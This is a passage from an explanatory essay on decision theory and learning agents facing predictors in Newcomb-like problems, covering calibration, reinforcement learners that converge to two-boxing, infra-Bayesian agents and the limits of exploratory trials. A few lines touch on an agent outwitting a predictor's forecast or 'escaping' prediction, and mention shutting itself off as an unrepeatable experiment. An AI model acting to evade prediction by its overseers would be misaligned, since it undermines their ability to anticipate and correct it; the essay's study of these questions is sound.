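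Accuracy fails in both results because the opponent's choice, or the sentence's truth, can differ for each forecast. Calibration requires only that groups of similar forecasts come true at the right rate, and a forecaster can achieve this if nobody can exploit small differences between forecasts. In Foster and Vohra's result, the random draw hides these differences from the opponent. In *Logical Induction*, the sentence's truth depends on the exact price, but the traders' strategies have to vary smoothly with prices, so a trader can't buy only when the price is just below 80 cents and sell only when it is just above.

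A forecaster can be well calibrated without understanding the player. If a player alternates between one-boxing and two-boxing, forecasting a 50% chance of one-boxing before every game is perfectly calibrated, even though the pattern is easy to predict. Stricter tests check calibration separately on odd and even-numbered games, and this forecast would fail them.

Even so, calibration is enough to stop a player profiting from unpredictability. Suppose a calibrated forecaster fills the opaque box with the probability it has just announced, and the player takes one box in a proportion q of a long series of games. The average forecast must then be close to q, so the player's average payoff is about the same as with the copier, and always taking one box earns the most. This follows arithmetically from the definition of calibration, and it holds however the player chooses, provided the player can't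 see the forecaster's random draws. The forecaster must be very well calibrated, because an average forecast that is too high by a tenth of a percentage point earns the player an extra $1,000 a game.

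## What agents learn from past outcomes

Foster and Vohra's forecaster learns from past games, and a player can do the same. A player that doesn't know the predictor's rule can learn only from its own results. The payoffs it compares largely determine whether it discovers that the forecasts depend on it.

### Repeating what has paid

The simplest learner repeats actions that were followed by high payoffs in similar situations, a procedure known as the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that such a learner ends up following evidential decision theory (EDT) in a series of Newcomb-like problems. He calls the proof trivial but notes that people often find the result surprising.

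Suppose a predictor foresees each choice with 90% accuracy, and a learner begins by trying each option ten times. If the predictor is right nine times out of ten for each option, the averages are

one-boxing: (9 × 1,000,000 + 1 × 0) / 10 = $900,000

two-boxing: (9 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,001,000) / 10 = $101,000

The learner takes one box from then on. An EDT agent facing the same predictor calculates the expected payoff given each act, which the learner estimates by averaging its payoffs after that act. The learner can do this without a view on whether its choice affects the box, and even though it can't check what it would have found if it had chosen differently. Oesterheld notes that such counterfactuals are untestable, which might make decision theories seem untestable too.

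A player that learns from its own results avoids being misled by some correlations. A blue-eyed player facing the eye-colour predictor always finds the opaque box empty, so it learns to take both boxes, even though one-boxers in the wider population are richer.

Results against the copier are harder to interpret because the learner can draw opposite conclusions about the same predictor, depending on how it chooses. If it tosses a fair coin before each game, its present choice is independent of its previous one. The box is then full half the time whatever the learner does, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more. If the learner repeats its previous choice 80% of the time, one-boxing does far better on average, as the forgetful EDT agent with the same habit expected.

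A learner that remembers its previous choice avoids this confusion, because once that choice is known, the present one gives no further evidence about the prediction. It finds that two-boxing always pays $1,000 more in the current game. To learn that one-boxing is worthwhile, it has to credit each act with some of the payoff from later games. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error what brings reward, usually do this with a discount factor, a weight on future rewards.

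### A predictor that knows only the odds

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such programs learn when the environment responds to their policy. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the act. In a "Newcomblike decision process" they can also depend directly on the policy, which here means the agent's current probability of taking each act in each state. A policy in this sense is narrower than a complete rule for every history, and the agent revises it as it learns.

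In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box can hold 10. If p is the agent's current probability of one-boxing, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. It knows the odds but can't foresee the agent's random draw. The expected rewards are

one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The agent earns the most, 10 per game, by always taking one box. But at any fixed p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, and a learner that compares its results from the two acts will find this difference.

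This explains an apparent conflict with Oesterheld's result. One researcher on the Alignment Forum claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box in the repeated problem because one-boxing gets it the money. That is plausible if the predictor foresees each act, since the learner then finds the opaque box full when it takes only that box and empty when it takes both. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version. They consider their own version, in which the predictor knows the agent's probabilities, more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code knows how likely each act is.

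Learners also differ in what they assign values to. In most earlier work, including Oesterheld's, the learner assigns values to whatever it chooses, which could be a whole policy. The learners in Bell and colleagues' paper choose a policy but assign values to single acts.

### Ratifiable policies

These learners keep an estimate, Q, of the reward from each act. In a problem with only one state, the update after taking an act is

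new Q = (1 − k) × old Q + k × reward

where k is the learning rate. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A "softmax" learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q / temperature). As the temperature falls, it concentrates on the act with the highest estimate.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act the agent might take under it has the highest expected reward available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. They prove that if a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a strongly ratifiable one. This result assumes that the learner favours the acts it estimates to be best in the limit, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If some other act were better under the final policy, a learner that kept trying that act would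 eventually learn this and change its policy.

Always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that always takes one box earns 10, but taking both would pay 15, so a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on one-boxing. If the agent always takes both boxes, taking only one would pay nothing, so the learner can settle on two-boxing, although this earns only half as much as always taking one box.

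Every Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy if its rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. The proof maps each policy to the set of policies that use only the best actions available when the environment responds to the original policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, and such a policy is strongly ratifiable.

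Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the odds are even. Whatever the agent's odds, it might choose the city where Death is waiting, while the other city is safe, so no policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think that real environments are often continuous, because even a predictor with the agent's code may have to estimate the odds by running that code repeatedly.

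There can also be several ratifiable policies. In their coordination game, the agent plays against someone who uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable. A learner could settle on b, because when it occasionally tried a, its opponent would nearly always play b and both would get nothing.

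A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy without randomness meets this condition. A learner that always one-boxes can keep getting 10 a game because it never discovers that two-boxing would yield 15.

An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can also do well without converging. Suppose it averages about 10 from thousands of one-boxings and 9.8 from ten two-boxings. It then tries two-boxing and gets 15, because the predictor expected one-boxing. Its average for two-boxing rises to about 10.3, so the learner switches to two-boxing. The predictor sees the new odds and leaves the box empty, so two-boxing now pays 5, and its average falls to about 9.8. The learner then returns to one-boxing. This cycle can repeat many times while the learner one-boxes in nearly every game.

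If the same learner had started by mostly two-boxing, its averages would be about 5 for taking two boxes and 0 for taking one, so it would have no reason to change. This example follows from the payoffs and the averaging rule and isn't in the paper. It shows that a proof about where a learner can converge doesn't establish how much the learner earns.

### Chasing a forecast

In other problems, a learner can keep adjusting to a forecast forever and do badly. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and Death chooses his city with the same probabilities as the agent. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy, with an average reward of 5, and the only strongly ratifiable one.

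An ε-greedy learner can't adopt this policy, because it always strongly favours one city. Suppose ε is 1% and the learner favours Damascus. Death goes there 99% of the time, so the average reward is 0.1 for staying in Damascus and 9.9 for fleeing to Aleppo. The learner's estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better, and the learner switches. Death switches too, the estimate for Aleppo falls, and the learner eventually returns to Damascus.

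The learner earns only about 0.2 a game throughout, because Death responds to its current odds, which are never close to even. Changing strategy doesn't help it escape, since each change immediately alters the forecast. Over a long series it might still visit each city about half the time, so its record could look like that of a player tossing a coin.

A softmax learner can mix more evenly. Bell and colleagues simulated one in an asymmetric version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5. If q is the probability of going to Aleppo, the two cities are equally good when

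10q = 10 − 5q, which means q = 2/3

This policy is the best and the only ratifiable one, and it earns about 6.67 a game. In the simulations, the temperature after n games was n to the power of −a, so a larger a meant faster cooling. The researchers ran 20,000 series of 5,000 games for most values of a, and 510,000 series for each value tested between 0.5 and 0.55. A series counted as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. The learner reliably found the best policy when cooling was slow enough. The success rate had a kink at a = 0.5, which the researchers believe is real but don't explain.

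Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues designed the "Repellor Problem" to show this. It has three acts arranged in a circle, and the reward for each act rises with how often the agent takes the next one. When the agent mixes the acts almost evenly, it also gets a bonus that is larger for the acts it takes more often. An even mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy, but any small departure from it makes the more frequent acts look better, so the learner moves further away. Bell and colleagues prove that if a softmax learner keeps exploring and has the same learning rate for every act, it almost surely never converges in this problem.

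The same problem seems to arise in "Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors", where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays with the same probabilities as the learner. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the learner switches to paper, scissors looks best, and then rock again. In five runs with an ε of 0.01, ε-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves in longer and longer cycles. The researchers conjecture that even the overall proportion of each move never settles, but they haven't proved it.

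They do prove a limit on such proportions for learners that explore less and less in single-state problems. If the proportions settle, every action whose share stays above zero must earn the same reward as the others when the agent always takes it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so such a learner can't settle into taking one box in 60% of games and both in the rest.

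### An agent that already knows the predictor

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the May 2026 paper with the perfect predictor described earlier, avoids these problems by having the agent evaluate policies instead of acts. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat the probabilities of some possibilities as unknown. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those possibilities.

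The predictor in the experiment has accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's choice | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $10 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $11 | $1 |

If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the earlier formula for the chance of a one-boxing forecast, in square brackets below, gives an expected payoff of

10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11)

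The last term is positive when α is above 0.55, so the agent should always take one box. Below 0.55 it should always take both, and at exactly 0.55 every p pays the same.

| Predictor's accuracy | Best one-boxing rate | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | any | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | 100% | $7.50 |
| 1.00 | 100% | $10.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding payoff. Using the same approach, the agent found the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

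The programmers gave the agent the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The paper states that there was nothing to learn, and the agent didn't update its beliefs after any game. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can choose well once it knows how forecasts depend on its policy, but not that it can discover this dependence from experience. The agent does learn in another of the paper's experiments, but that experiment has no predictor, only two slot machines, one of which may be dangerous.

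The worst-case rule probably made no difference in the Newcomb test either, because the agent had no uncertainty about the predictor's accuracy. If it had known only that the accuracy was between 0.5 and 1, the rule would have had it choose by tossing a fair coin. With the payoffs above, one-boxing half the time earns $5.50 on average whatever the accuracy, while always one-boxing guarantees an average of only $5 and always two-boxing only $1. The coin toss protects the agent against a poor predictor, but against a perfect one it earns $4.50 less per game than always one-boxing.

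### Learning from games that nobody played

An agent may be able to learn about a predictor before meeting it. Abram Demski has suggested that an agent can treat even a single game as one of a series by working through similar games that are simple enough to analyse. These can include the same game between players who have had less time to think.

Demski calls the order in which calculations depend on one another "logical time". Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the game that would follow, sees that it ends in defeat, and leaves the bishop alone. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than the real move, because the real move depends on it. He intends this as an informal aid to intuition and isn't trying to define it formally.

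On this view, even players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma could play tit-for-tat by responding to what happened in the simpler games. But this treats the game as repeated, and in repeated games almost any outcome can be stable, including nearly constant defection. It is also hard in these games to separate learning how the other player behaves from teaching them how to behave.

A predictor can learn in the same way. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, Demski imagined a predictor that is much slower than the agent, as in "agent simulates predictor", but has access to the agent's source code. The predictor could use logical induction to learn from closely analogous cases, and would probably predict the first round correctly, before the agent had any record. A CDT agent that cares little about the future has no reputational reason to one-box in that round, but Demski argued that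 it would earn more there if it were the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes.

The other researcher asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. The agent might learn this by meeting many such predictors in turn, but it would then have learned an ordinary model in which taking one box makes the money appear. The researcher also objected that a much more powerful agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski agreed that it could, but saw no motive for it to do so in this case.

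Demski proposed that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time training on randomly sampled smaller versions of the problem. The agent might then notice that deciding early leads to better outcomes, because a slow predictor can follow only the early part of its reasoning. He accepted that the agent might notice this too late, and that taking both boxes would then probably be the best it could do.

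The other researcher described a similar learner in an ordinary series of games. The learner could discover that if it avoids heavy computation and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. Both ideas are sketches rather than experiments, but they suggest that an agent could learn to keep its reasoning simple enough to predict, which is nearly the opposite of learning to escape.

### Testing promises of high rewards

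*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a more formal theory of learning under limited computing power. Its agent faces an endless sequence of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. For each one, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. The theory doesn't define what the agent would have received from the other options.

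The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

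Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs could not choose consistently, because it would know which option it was going to take and see that the one it was not taking would pay more.

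A learning agent can reject a hypothesis only finitely often if it recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 1/2, because that prediction is always right. From some point on, the agent's own estimates must therefore be at least 1/2. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must also earn at least 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking the safe option nearly always. Another hypothesis might predict a reward of 1 for the other option, but the agent gets 0 whenever it tests this, because the reward of 1 is available only when the agent doesn't take that option.

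The theory can be applied to two of the earlier predictors, though its examples don't include them. Suppose a habitual two-boxer tests a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises a million dollars. A simulator that foresees every act, including the tests, fills the box each time. The agent receives the promised million in every test, so it can't dismiss the hypothesis. With the copier, the box is empty in every isolated test because the agent's previous choice was two-boxing. The agent can then reject the hypothesis, even though steady one-boxing would make it rich. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately restrict their theory to learning what pays best in the present decision, so it doesn't cover learning to build a reputation.

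Computationally limited agents can provably meet the two conditions. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can also provably converge to any outcome, including a coordinated mixture, that gives each at least what it could guarantee on its own. So even agents that meet these demanding conditions may not learn to reach the best available outcome.

### What a trial can show

An agent that deliberately tries an act learns what it will lead to only if the predictor responds to trials as it does to ordinary choices. Bell and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a self-driving car by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. On careful days the car has fewer accidents and its trips take only a little longer, so the company makes every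 car careful.

Once other drivers learn this, they cut in front of the cars and refuse to give way. Journeys take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a single day, but the company needed to know the effect once other drivers had come to expect it.

A player that always takes both boxes can make a similar mistake when it tries one-boxing. The table uses the usual boxes to compare what a single trial of one-boxing earns with what steady one-boxing would eventually earn.

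| Predictor | Opaque box in a single trial | Long-run payoff from steady one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that foresees the trial | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor that knows only the odds | Almost always empty | $1,000,000 |
| Copier | Empty | $1,000,000 |
| Tally predictor | Empty | $1,000,000 |
| Eye colour, for a blue-eyed player | Empty | $0 |

Four of the five trials usually end with an empty box, but only the blue-eyed player is right to conclude that one-boxing never pays. The copier is especially misleading because it fills the box in the game after the trial, when the player has gone back to taking both boxes and so wins $1,001,000. A learner that credits each payoff to the choice made in the same game will count this as a success for two-boxing.

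In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Scott Garrabrant points out that an act can have different results when an agent tries it as an experiment than when the agent takes it because it thinks the act is best. If a private random source triggers the experiments, and nothing else responds to that source, the experiments measure only the act's causal effect. Garrabrant concludes that giving an agent true randomness in effect lets it implement CDT. This is why Bell and colleagues' learners, whose predictor can't foresee the random draw, come to rate two-boxing as better.

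His example is a game of matching pennies against Omega, in which the player wins if both show the same side. Omega knows the player's probability of showing heads but not the outcome. It shows heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. Suppose the player shows heads with probability 10%. Omega always shows heads, so the player wins whenever it shows heads and loses whenever it shows tails. If the player concludes from these results that it should always show heads, Omega will show tails and the player will lose every game. The player's best strategy is to show heads with probability one half, which wins half the games.

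A player's chance of winning rises with the probability of heads up to one half and then falls. Experiments on single acts don't reveal this, so the player has to try different probabilities, playing enough games with each to measure the results. Similarly, a car company could make a whole fleet drive carefully in one city and wait for other drivers to notice.

Longer trials take account of the predictor's response, but the player loses more during them. A player that has taken both boxes 100 times against the tally predictor would have to take one box 101 times, finding nothing each time, before the predictor filled the box again. A learner that gave up after 50 of those games would have good evidence for the wrong conclusion that switching to one box doesn't help.

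An agent also can't repeat some experiments, such as shutting itself off. Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores but learns from simulated worlds in which its random source makes it explore. This is safer, but it works only if the environment isn't also learning from those worlds. A predictor that watched the simulations could reward or punish the agent in the real world for its simulated actions, so the agent couldn't choose well just by comparing how the simulated worlds turned out.
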